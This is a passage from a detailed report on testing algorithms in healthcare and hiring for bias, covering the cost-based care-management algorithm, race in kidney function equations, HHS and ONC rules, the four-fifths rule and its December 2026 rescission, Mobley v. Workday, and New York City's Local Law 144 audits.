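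The researchers then simulated a program without this gap. They replaced the healthiest white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Cost in place of need

The developer had trained the algorithm to predict patients' medical costs for the next year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later incurred $5,147 in costs and white patients $4,995. A bank validator who compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong.

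But costs measure the care people receive, which may be less than they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' own prejudices. Whatever the reasons, patients who had received too little care got lower scores, which made them less likely to receive extra help.

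Cost was an understandable target because the programs are partly meant to save money, and an actuarial society had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it. It would also be a sensible target for setting a budget. But care management works mainly by preventing emergencies, and it increases spending on primary care. Even a hospital that wanted only to save money would have done better to predict avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

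### Changing the target

The researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted, to find out how much the choice of target mattered. None used race as an input. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest in data held back from training.

| Model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
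|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, but this hardly matters if the program is for sick people. The monitor at Upstart would have missed this kind of improvement because its search kept the same target.

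The 26.7% is also a better guide than the 46.5% to what a developer could achieve, because the simulation behind the 46.5% used patients' actual illnesses in the year concerned, which nobody knows in advance.

Doctors' review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference well within chance. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted illness in each score band, the figure would have been 26.9%.

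### The developer's response

The researchers contacted the developer after finishing their analysis. The paper does not name the company, but news reports identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

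The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They planned to include improvements in a later version of the product. This was a quick and constructive response, especially since no agreement or court required it. However, the 84% figure comes from an experiment and measures bias by illness, which the new target was built to include. Bias on other measures of need might have fallen by less, and the paper has no results for patients selected by a corrected product.

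### Why selection rates would have missed it

The algorithm would have passed the adverse impact ratio test that lenders use. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. That implies selection rates of roughly 4.5% for Black patients and 2.8% for white patients, a ratio of 1.6 in favor of Black patients. But Black patients were also sicker, averaging 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients, so a program based on need should have selected them even more often.

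Equal selection rates are a poor goal when groups differ in how much care they need. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) argues more generally that fairness measures should be used carefully in medicine because patient populations and the consequences of errors vary.

Comparing outcomes at the same score avoids this problem, but only if the tester picks the right outcome. The 2019 algorithm passed when the outcome was cost and failed when it was illness. A hospital should therefore write down what a tool is for, check whether the developer trained it to predict that, and only then compare groups.

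### When a group difference is justified

Some group differences in medicine are clearly correct. For example, a tool should refer more women than men for breast cancer screening. The equation that laboratories use to estimate kidney function is a harder case.

The equation estimates kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The version published in 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine, on average, at the same measured kidney function. Researchers often attributed this difference to greater muscle mass, but the evidence was weak.

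Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and the equation gives both a result of 18 before any adjustment for race. In the United States, patients can start accumulating time on the kidney transplant waiting list at 20 or below. The white patient qualifies, but the adjustment raises the Black patient's result to about 21, which is too high to qualify. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organizations recommended a new equation without race. The national transplant network later prohibited the race adjustment and let Black candidates recover lost waiting time. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,000 had done so, gaining about two years on average.

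*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) compared estimates of kidney function with direct measurements and found that removing race from the equation did not make it more accurate for everyone.

| Equation | Typical error, Black patients | Typical error, other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

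By the equal-score test, the new equation has a larger gap between the groups than the old one, in the opposite direction. A hospital that only checked for equal accuracy would therefore have kept the old equation. The task force's choice still seems reasonable because of how the errors affect patients. An estimate that is too high can delay a transplant, while one that is too low brings a patient to a specialist sooner, although it can also lead doctors to prescribe too small a dose of a drug. Race is also a crude stand-in for whatever in the body affects creatinine.

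Better measurement avoids much of the dilemma. Inker and colleagues found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate and reduced the differences between groups without using race. Their equation still includes sex. A group variable is easiest to justify when it improves the estimate of a patient's actual health and doctors have no practical way to measure the underlying cause.

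### The nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, including nearly all hospitals. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule applying this ban to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that the term covers paper flowcharts for sorting patients as well as software.

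Since May 2025 the rule has also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use a protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The old kidney equation is an obvious example. The requirement suits the care-management algorithm less well, because that algorithm left out race. A hospital would have had to identify it anyway, since it used age and sex, but staff looking for misuse of those two inputs would have had no particular reason to compare illness by race. The general ban applies whatever the inputs are, but doesn't require a hospital to run that comparison.

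The rule was still in force in late 2026. A federal court struck down its provisions on gender identity in October 2025 but not the part on decision tools. An HHS notice published in the Federal Register (2026) on June 2 confirmed that the remaining provisions are still in effect.

However, its reach is now less certain. According to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), HHS issued a final rule in 2026 that ended its use of disparate impact under Title VI, the civil rights law on federally funded programs. Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital could argue that a neutral tool that predicts cost does not discriminate, whatever its effects. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed.

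### The disclosure rule and its repeal

The second duty fell on software companies. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2024), which certifies electronic health records, added requirements for decision support to its program. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes", including who built and funded the tool, its intended use, its training data, its performance and how the developer would monitor it. The duty applied when the tool came as part of the certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). A hospital that bought a separate product to score insurance claims might not have received this information.

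ONC has now repealed this requirement. It had proposed to remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports that the final rule removes only 14, but the rule still eliminates the source attributes and developers' duty to apply risk management to predictive tools. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) gives the publication date as October 28, 2026, and the main effective date as December 28.

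Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes ONC's reasons, which were that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it, and some pointed out that the main readers of the disclosures were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. That is a good reply to ONC's first argument, because a doctor mid-shift has no time to study training data, but a purchasing committee could have asked why a tool for finding sick patients predicted cost. ONC's third argument is weak, because the FDA does not review many of these tools and HHS has itself narrowed discrimination law. But the requirement lasted less than two years, and there is little evidence on whether it led hospitals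 to reject or correct biased tools.

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their contracts and require them again with every model update. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

### Whether hospitals test their tools

Many hospitals were not testing for bias before these duties took effect. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger systems were more likely to test. Practice may well have improved since 2023, but the survey suggests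 patients at poorer hospitals get less protection.

A hospital that reports testing for bias may have done very little testing. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models in use produce biased results. One hospital might compare how sick patients of different races are at the same risk score, while another only confirms that race is not an input, and both could report on a survey that they test for bias.

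Small hospitals also have too few patients for some tests. Suppose a tool flags 150 patients, 20 of them Black, and the number of chronic conditions per patient has a standard deviation of 2.5. The difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 1.2 conditions, so the hospital could not distinguish a gap of 1.0, the size found in the 2019 study, from chance. The developer, with records from millions of patients, could detect a much smaller gap, so it makes sense for developers to run the equal-score test on pooled data and for hospitals to concentrate on whether the target suits their program.

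Hospitals can also learn from records of how often staff overrule a tool. Nonalgorithmic cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the figure to 84%, so clinicians reversed more than half of the AI's decisions not to approve. A hospital with similar records could compare reversal rates by group, although the 2019 study suggests that reviewers may share a tool's bias or miss it.

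### A language model with no score

The hospital's language model that summarizes patients' records produces no risk score, and its developer did not train it to predict any medical outcome. The hospital therefore needs to adapt the equal-score test before using it on this model.

One option is to turn the summaries into scores by having nurses read only the summary, without knowing the patient's race, and rate how urgently the patient needs care from 1 to 5. The hospital would then compare later health among patients with the same rating. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients receive a 3, and a routine blood test soon afterwards is dangerously abnormal for 9% of the Black patients and 6% of the white patients. Chance would not easily explain that difference, which suggests that the summaries make Black patients seem healthier than they are. The hospital would have to repeat the ratings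 with the full records to find out whether the model or the nurses caused the difference.

The choice of target also matters when a hospital tests summaries by comparing them with patients' records. A patient who has seen few specialists has a sparse record, so even a perfectly faithful summary will leave out illnesses that nobody diagnosed, much as an accurate cost forecast missed illnesses that nobody treated. To detect these omissions, the hospital needs information from outside the record, such as a new examination or an interview with the patient.

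As in lending, experiments that change only the stated race would miss this kind of problem. They would also have missed the 2019 problem, because the algorithm did not use race as an input.

The method transfers more directly if the hospital asks a language model to choose patients for care management. The instruction then largely determines what the model selects for, as a training target would. "List the highest-risk patients" could mean those likely to cost the most or those who are sickest, and the model may use either meaning. The hospital can ask explicitly for the patients with the most uncontrolled illness, run both instructions on last year's records and compare the patients each one selects. It could do this in an afternoon, without training new models as Obermeyer and colleagues had to for their comparison.

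## Employment tests: the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule

The care-management algorithm was biased because its developer trained it to predict the wrong thing. Employers can make a similar mistake by choosing workers based on a test that has little to do with the job. In 1978 federal agencies turned the Supreme Court's 1971 ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* into a procedure for checking such tests, which employers have used ever since. The EEOC voted to rescind the procedure in December 2026.

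### From Griggs to the 1978 Guidelines

*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* concerned a power plant in North Carolina. Until 1965 the company had employed Black workers only in its labor department, where the highest-paying job paid less than the lowest-paying job in any other department. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it began requiring new employees in the other departments to pass two aptitude tests in addition to having a high school diploma. The Supreme Court cited census figures showing that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the diploma requirement were doing their jobs satisfactorily.

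Although the lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, the Supreme Court struck down both requirements because the company could not show that either had much to do with job performance. Employers then needed to know what evidence would be enough, and federal agencies at first gave conflicting advice. In 1978 the EEOC, the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines cover almost anything an employer uses to choose people, including informal interviews, so a language model that ranks résumés is also a selection procedure. Their two main parts deal with measuring adverse impact and validating the test.

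### Measuring adverse impact

To calculate a group's adverse impact ratio, an employer divides the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The four-fifths threshold (0.8) was never a firm rule. A ratio above it could still count against an employer if the gap was both statistically and practically significant, while a lower ratio might not if there were only a few applicants.

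Statisticians often use a z-score to check whether chance could explain a gap:

z = (rate A − rate B) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/nA + 1/nB)]

Here p is the selection rate for both groups combined, and nA and nB are the numbers of applicants in the two groups. The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. Courts often treat a z of about 2 or more as significant, because chance would produce a gap that large only about 5% of the time.

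| Employer | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 0.67 | 2.3 |
| Small shop | 6 of 10 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| National retailer | 10,000 of 20,000 (50.0%) | 9,700 of 20,000 (48.5%) | 0.97 | 3.0 |

The factory selected 80 of 150 applicants, or 53%. With groups of this size, chance would typically produce a gap of about 8.6 percentage points between their selection rates. The actual gap is 20 points, or 2.3 times as large, so the factory needs to explain the difference.

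The shop has the same ratio, but if it had selected one more person from group B, both rates would have been 60%. If it had drawn eight of the 15 names at random, group B would have received two places or fewer about 43% of the time, so the ratio is almost no evidence that the shop's selection process favors group A.

The retailer easily passes the four-fifths rule, although chance would produce a gap like this less than 0.3% of the time. In a real case of this kind, about 1.3% of the Boston police department's drug tests on Black officers' hair came back positive over eight years, compared with 0.3% for white officers. The ratio of the pass rates was 0.99, but in 2014 a federal appeals court held that the officers had shown a disparate impact because the difference was statistically significant.

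### Testing at very large scale

AI hiring tools can process far more applicants than the retailer. With a million applicants in each group and a selection rate near 50%, a gap of only 0.14 percentage points would give a z of 2. No tool selects two large groups at exactly equal rates, so almost any tool would fail if a regulator looked only at significance. A significance test on this many applicants mostly shows that the gap is real, and someone still has to decide whether it is large enough to matter.

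The four-fifths rule doesn't answer that question well either. The retailer's gap of 1.5 points meant 300 fewer places for group B. With a million applicants in the group, the same gap would mean 15,000 fewer. The result also depends on whether the employer counts passes or failures. If 95% of one group and 80% of another pass a screen, the ratio of pass rates is 0.84, but members of the second group are four times as likely to fail. A regulator could set a stricter ratio for automated tools, as the monitor at Upstart did with 0.90, and require companies to report the number of people affected.

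A large number of decisions can also make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose a tester runs a language model 100 times on the shop's 15 applicants and the overall selection rates stay the same. The model has made 1,500 decisions, and the formula gives a z of 7.3, but there are still only 15 people. The extra runs show how consistently the model treats those applicants but provide very little evidence of how it would treat others, so the tester should count people rather than runs.

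### Showing that a test is job related

Under the Guidelines, an employer can keep using a test that has an adverse impact if it validates the test with any of three kinds of evidence.

| Kind of validity | What the employer shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict, or correlate with, important parts of job performance | Applicants with higher scores later resolve more customer complaints |
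| Content | The test is a representative sample of the job | A translator translates a document |
| Construct | The test measures a characteristic that is important for success in the job | A test measures attention to detail, which matters for proofreading |

To gather criterion-related evidence, an employer might test applicants, hire some of them without looking at the scores, and compare scores with performance a year later. A test can be useful without being very accurate. If scores correlate at 0.3 with performance, about 60% of people in the top half of scores will be above-average performers, compared with 50% chosen at random. The employer would need about 85 employees for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, so a company with a dozen salespeople can't do this kind of study alone.

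The performance measure also needs checking. If supervisors underrate their Black employees, a test that predicts those ratings will look valid, just as the care-management algorithm looked accurate because it predicted costs well. Counts of resolved complaints are a better measure than general impressions, provided that all employees get equally difficult customers.

### Could anyone validate a language model?

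An employer could validate a language model's ranking by treating the rank as a test score. Suppose a company still has the original applications of its 400 customer-service agents. It removes the names, asks the model to rank the applications for this job, and compares the ranks with how well the agents have performed. The comparison is useful evidence even if nobody understands how the model works.

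The company can also repeat the study easily. It would have to find employees to take a new paper test, but it can run a new version of the model on the stored applications in an hour. This partly solves the problem of constantly changing models, which banks and device makers also face.

However, the results could mislead the company because it doesn't know how the applicants it rejected would have performed. If recruiters hired only people with strong applications, the correlation may be much lower among employees than among all applicants. As in tests on old loans, the model's training data may also reveal the outcome. For example, it might include an online profile that mentions an agent's later promotion. Applicants also increasingly use AI to write their résumés, so results from old applications may not hold for new ones. The company should therefore check the results on people it has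 hired recently.

Content evidence is a poor fit for an overall ranking. The Guidelines do not accept it for tests that claim to measure traits such as judgment or leadership, and a model asked for the "best" candidates is probably inferring traits like these. Content evidence could work if the model graded a sample of the job, such as a reply to an angry customer, and its grades agreed with those of experienced managers. Construct evidence would be even harder to use, because the company would have to find out what the ranking measures before showing that it matters for the job.

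Employers are the obvious choice to run these studies because they know the job and have the performance records, but few have enough people in each job. Title VII also requires a practice to be related to "the position in question", so a study of salespeople does not justify using the tool on accountants. A hiring vendor could combine data from many customers. The Guidelines allow an employer to rely on someone else's study if the jobs are similar enough, but they do not accept a test's general reputation or its publisher's promotional material as evidence. By that standard, a language model's benchmark scores would not be accepted either. Industrial psychologists know how to design the studies, and the developer of a general-purpose model can contribute little beyond keeping versions available long enough to test.

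### Whether a vendor can be liable

A vendor has more reason to run such studies if applicants can sue it. *Mobley v. Workday*, the case about Workday's screening software, is the main test of whether they can. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and was rejected every time, once in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools evaluated, ranked and in some cases automatically rejected applicants.

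Workday argued that it was not the applicants' employer, but Title VII's definition of an employer includes an employer's agents, and in July 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue on that basis. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that Workday's customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates. The decision relied heavily on how much the software decided automatically. According to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, the same theory applies to the claims under federal age and disability discrimination laws.

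If this reasoning holds, a company that sells a résumé-ranking service built on someone else's language model could also be an agent. But the model's developer doesn't know what its customers do, and it could argue that no employer has asked it to choose candidates. An employer that writes its own prompt for a general model may therefore have no vendor to share liability with.

The case has moved slowly since then. On May 16, 2025, the court conditionally approved the collective action on age. Other applicants aged 40 and over had until March 7, 2026, to join, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026). In January 2026 Workday argued that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the age law at all. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but the district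 court hearing the case reached the opposite conclusion in 2017.

That argument did not end the case. On June 22, 2026, the judge also refused to dismiss the claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). This appears to be the latest significant ruling, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

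If the case goes to trial, the plaintiffs will need to compare applicants for similar jobs at the same company and then combine the results. Simply pooling applicants across all of Workday's customers could show a disparity that exists at none of them. Suppose one company has 8,000 applicants under 40 and 2,000 older ones, and advances 40% of each group. Another has 2,000 younger applicants and 8,000 older ones, and advances 10% of each group. Together they advance 34% of younger applicants and 16% of older ones, a ratio of 0.47, although neither company favors younger applicants.

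The federal government has changed its position during the case. The EEOC originally supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed, citing AI guidance it has since deleted (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*).

### The constitutional dispute

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as her agency applied them. The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, answered on June 9 in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact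 Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

The opinion argues mainly that the government may not pressure employers into doing what the Constitution forbids the government itself to do. An employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results will track them by race and adjust its decisions until the numbers look acceptable. The opinion therefore accepts disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out" practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

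An employer whose test produces a racial disparity can be sued whether it uses the results or discards them. The best example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters an exam for promotion to captain. About 64% of white candidates and 37.5% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and discarded the results, and a group of mostly white firefighters sued. They won in the Supreme Court in 2009 because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit.

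The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to the burden of validation. It counts 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, and argues that employers will be tempted to adjust their hiring by race instead. In its view, aptitude tests and high school diplomas are presumptively job related. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule requiring employees to be able to lift 100 pounds, which excludes more women than men. If the heaviest box in the warehouse weighs 60 pounds, the employer would struggle to validate the rule under the Guidelines. Under the opinion's looser standard, the employer might only have to explain that it wanted a margin of safety.

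Supporters of the Guidelines can reply that an employer with a validated test doesn't have to equalize selection rates between groups. A test with a ratio of 0.59 is lawful if it predicts performance and the applicants can't identify a suitable alternative. Supporters can also point to the Civil Rights Act of 1991, in which Congress said it was adopting the meaning of "business necessity" and "job related" from *Griggs* and other early cases. That is hard to reconcile with a presumption in favor of diplomas and aptitude tests, the requirements the Court rejected in *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel responds that Duke Power's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests suggested intentional discrimination. They did, but the Court accepted the finding that the company had not intended to discriminate and still ruled against it.

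The practical argument depends on how often employers respond to the threat of a lawsuit by hiring according to race. The opinion cites court cases and law-review articles but no figures. Lucas told NPR that after 2020 some companies paid managers to meet diversity targets (*Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*, 2026). This is evidence of race-conscious hiring, but those companies were acting on public promises, so it doesn't show that the Guidelines caused such hiring.

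In the Justice Department's announcement, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said the opinion would let businesses "hire based on performance". But employers find out whether a test predicts performance by running a validation study. Simplifying the documentation would have addressed much of the complaint about cost and kept that evidence.

The opinion's focus on intent would matter a great deal for AI, because an employer that buys a ranking tool usually doesn't know why it prefers one résumé to another, and a language model has no intentions that a court would recognize. If plaintiffs could win only when circumstances pointed to deliberate discrimination, most accidental disparities caused by AI tools would be lawful. But AI also makes the adjustment that worries the Office of Legal Counsel much easier. An employer could try 50 prompts and keep the one with the best ratio, without checking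 whether that prompt picks better employees.

### The votes of December 2026

OPM, the federal personnel office, acted first. On July 31 it removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, although federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures (NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*). SHRM reported that the EEOC approved its final rule, and TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* says the vote was 2-1 on December 8. The final rule rescinds the selection standards, including the four-fifths rule.

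Employers will need the published rule to know exactly what has changed and when. The National Law Review reported before the vote that the EEOC was handling the Guidelines in two rulemakings. It expected the one on validation to take effect in January 2027, and according to the EEOC's summary, it would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. In practice, however, the Justice Department is unlikely to enforce standards it considers unconstitutional.

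On December 8 the EEOC also voted 2-1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers in each job category, as they had since 1966. The requirement covered tens of thousands of companies, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The July proposal in the Federal Register also covered five related reports. The agency argued that the reports imposed a substantial burden for too little benefit (Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2026)). Lucas added that the reports may encourage discrimination against people who are not considered minorities, and that investigators can still subpoena the data they need.

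Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democrat, replied that "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." Karla Gilbride, the EEOC's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that investigators used the reports to decide which employers to look at. Subpoenas are a poor substitute for the reports because investigators must already suspect a company before they ask for its data.

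The reports have never been enough to prove that a hiring tool discriminates, since they cover employees and not rejected applicants. They could still have helped researchers with access to them study AI. If 500 companies adopt the same ranking tool in one year, researchers will now find it much harder to compare changes in those companies' workforces with changes at similar companies that do not adopt it.

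### What remains

Disparate-impact claims under Title VII and state law survive, and Crowell & Moring point out that the Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law. Employers can still lose these cases, though they will probably borrow the opinion's arguments. Judges have relied on significance tests and validation studies for decades, and a vote by the EEOC doesn't overturn their decisions. The opinion expressly does not address the federal age-discrimination law, so it does not directly threaten the age claims against Workday, which have progressed furthest.

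However, applicants will have to do more to prove discrimination themselves. Few people know that software rejected them, and fewer can afford a statistician. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicts fewer federal cases about AI tools and more private and state ones. New York City requires employers to have some hiring tools audited.

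California has some of the most detailed state rules. Its regulations have long adopted the 1978 Guidelines by reference, which should keep the federal method in use there. Rules that took effect on October 1, 2025, apply the state's ban on employment discrimination to automated decision systems. An employer's agent can include a company that screens applicants for it, even if software does the screening. Courts may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years, so a rejected applicant in California may be able to obtain the figures needed to calculate a ratio and a z-score.

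## New York City's mandatory bias audits

Since July 5, 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the world's first such requirement for commercial software. The City Council created the requirement in 2021 by passing Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces. The law only requires employers to measure and disclose any disparity, whereas the federal Guidelines required an employer whose test had an adverse impact to show that the test was related to the job.

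### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give people a simple score, ranking, classification or recommendation for jobs or promotions. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, it does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

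If an employer uses a language model to rank applicants, the law covers the tool when the ranking counts for 40% of the decision and no other factor counts for more than 30%. It doesn't cover the same tool when the ranking counts for 30% and an interview counts for 40%. The employer could probably also avoid the law by having the model write a paragraph about each applicant instead of giving a score.

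The employer has to arrange the audit, even if it rents the tool from a vendor. The city has little power over software companies based elsewhere.

### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. For a tool that scores people, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the full sample's median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio, the city's name for the adverse impact ratio. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

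Combining race and sex categories can reveal disparities that don't appear when each is measured separately. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 white women, 60 of 100 Black men, 40 of 100 white men and 40 of 100 Black women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 50%, and so do Black and white applicants. But Black women and white men each have an impact ratio of 0.67.

The scoring rate is less useful, because few employers interview everyone above the median. In this invented example, men's scores are slightly higher on average and equally spread out:

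| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Score above the median | 550 | 450 | 0.82 |
| Score in the top 5% | 63 | 37 | 0.59 |

An employer that interviews only the top 5% could publish the 0.82.

The employer must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website and notify applicants that it uses the tool. It doesn't have to offer them another way to apply unless some other law requires one. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

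The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require an employer to change or stop using a tool with a low ratio. It also doesn't require validation, so even a tool that scored applicants at random could get excellent audit results. The required audits don't cover age or disability, so they wouldn't test for the age discrimination that applicants allege against Workday. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in practice often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

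### How many employers complied

In the fall of 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers had drawn the employers at random from a list of mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so professional jobs were overrepresented. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices, including 14 audits and 12 notices among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

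Nobody knows how many of the 267 employers used a tool that the law covers, so these figures don't show that 95% of them broke it. With 14 audits, the compliance rate would be about 50% if 10% of the employers used such a tool, and about 7% if 80% did. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this problem, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

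The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, has better evidence of violations. His December 2025 report covered the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance in the same group (AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*). One company could account for several of the 17 instances, so they don't give a rate of non-compliance either. But they suggest that the city missed problems even at companies it had chosen to examine. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

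### Why so few audits appeared

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. Researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the nonprofit Data & Society interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024). Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition of a covered tool. Civil society groups had warned the city that the "substantially assist" condition would let employers declare themselves exempt.

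Publishing an unfavorable audit can also be riskier than publishing nothing. Suppose an employer sees a 2% chance that the city will fine it $100,000 for not publishing, and a 5% chance that a bad audit will lead to a $1 million settlement with rejected applicants. Its expected cost is $2,000 if it hides the audit and $50,000 if it publishes it. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The federal government's retreat from disparate impact has reduced the risk of publishing, but private plaintiffs can still use the results.

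The city has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Applicants who never receive a notice don't know that software scored them, so they have no reason to complain. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), reported that the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

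### What the published audits show

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analyzed every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They collected 116 audits from 44 reports, and each audit covered one tool for one type of job. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits lacked this information for most applicants.

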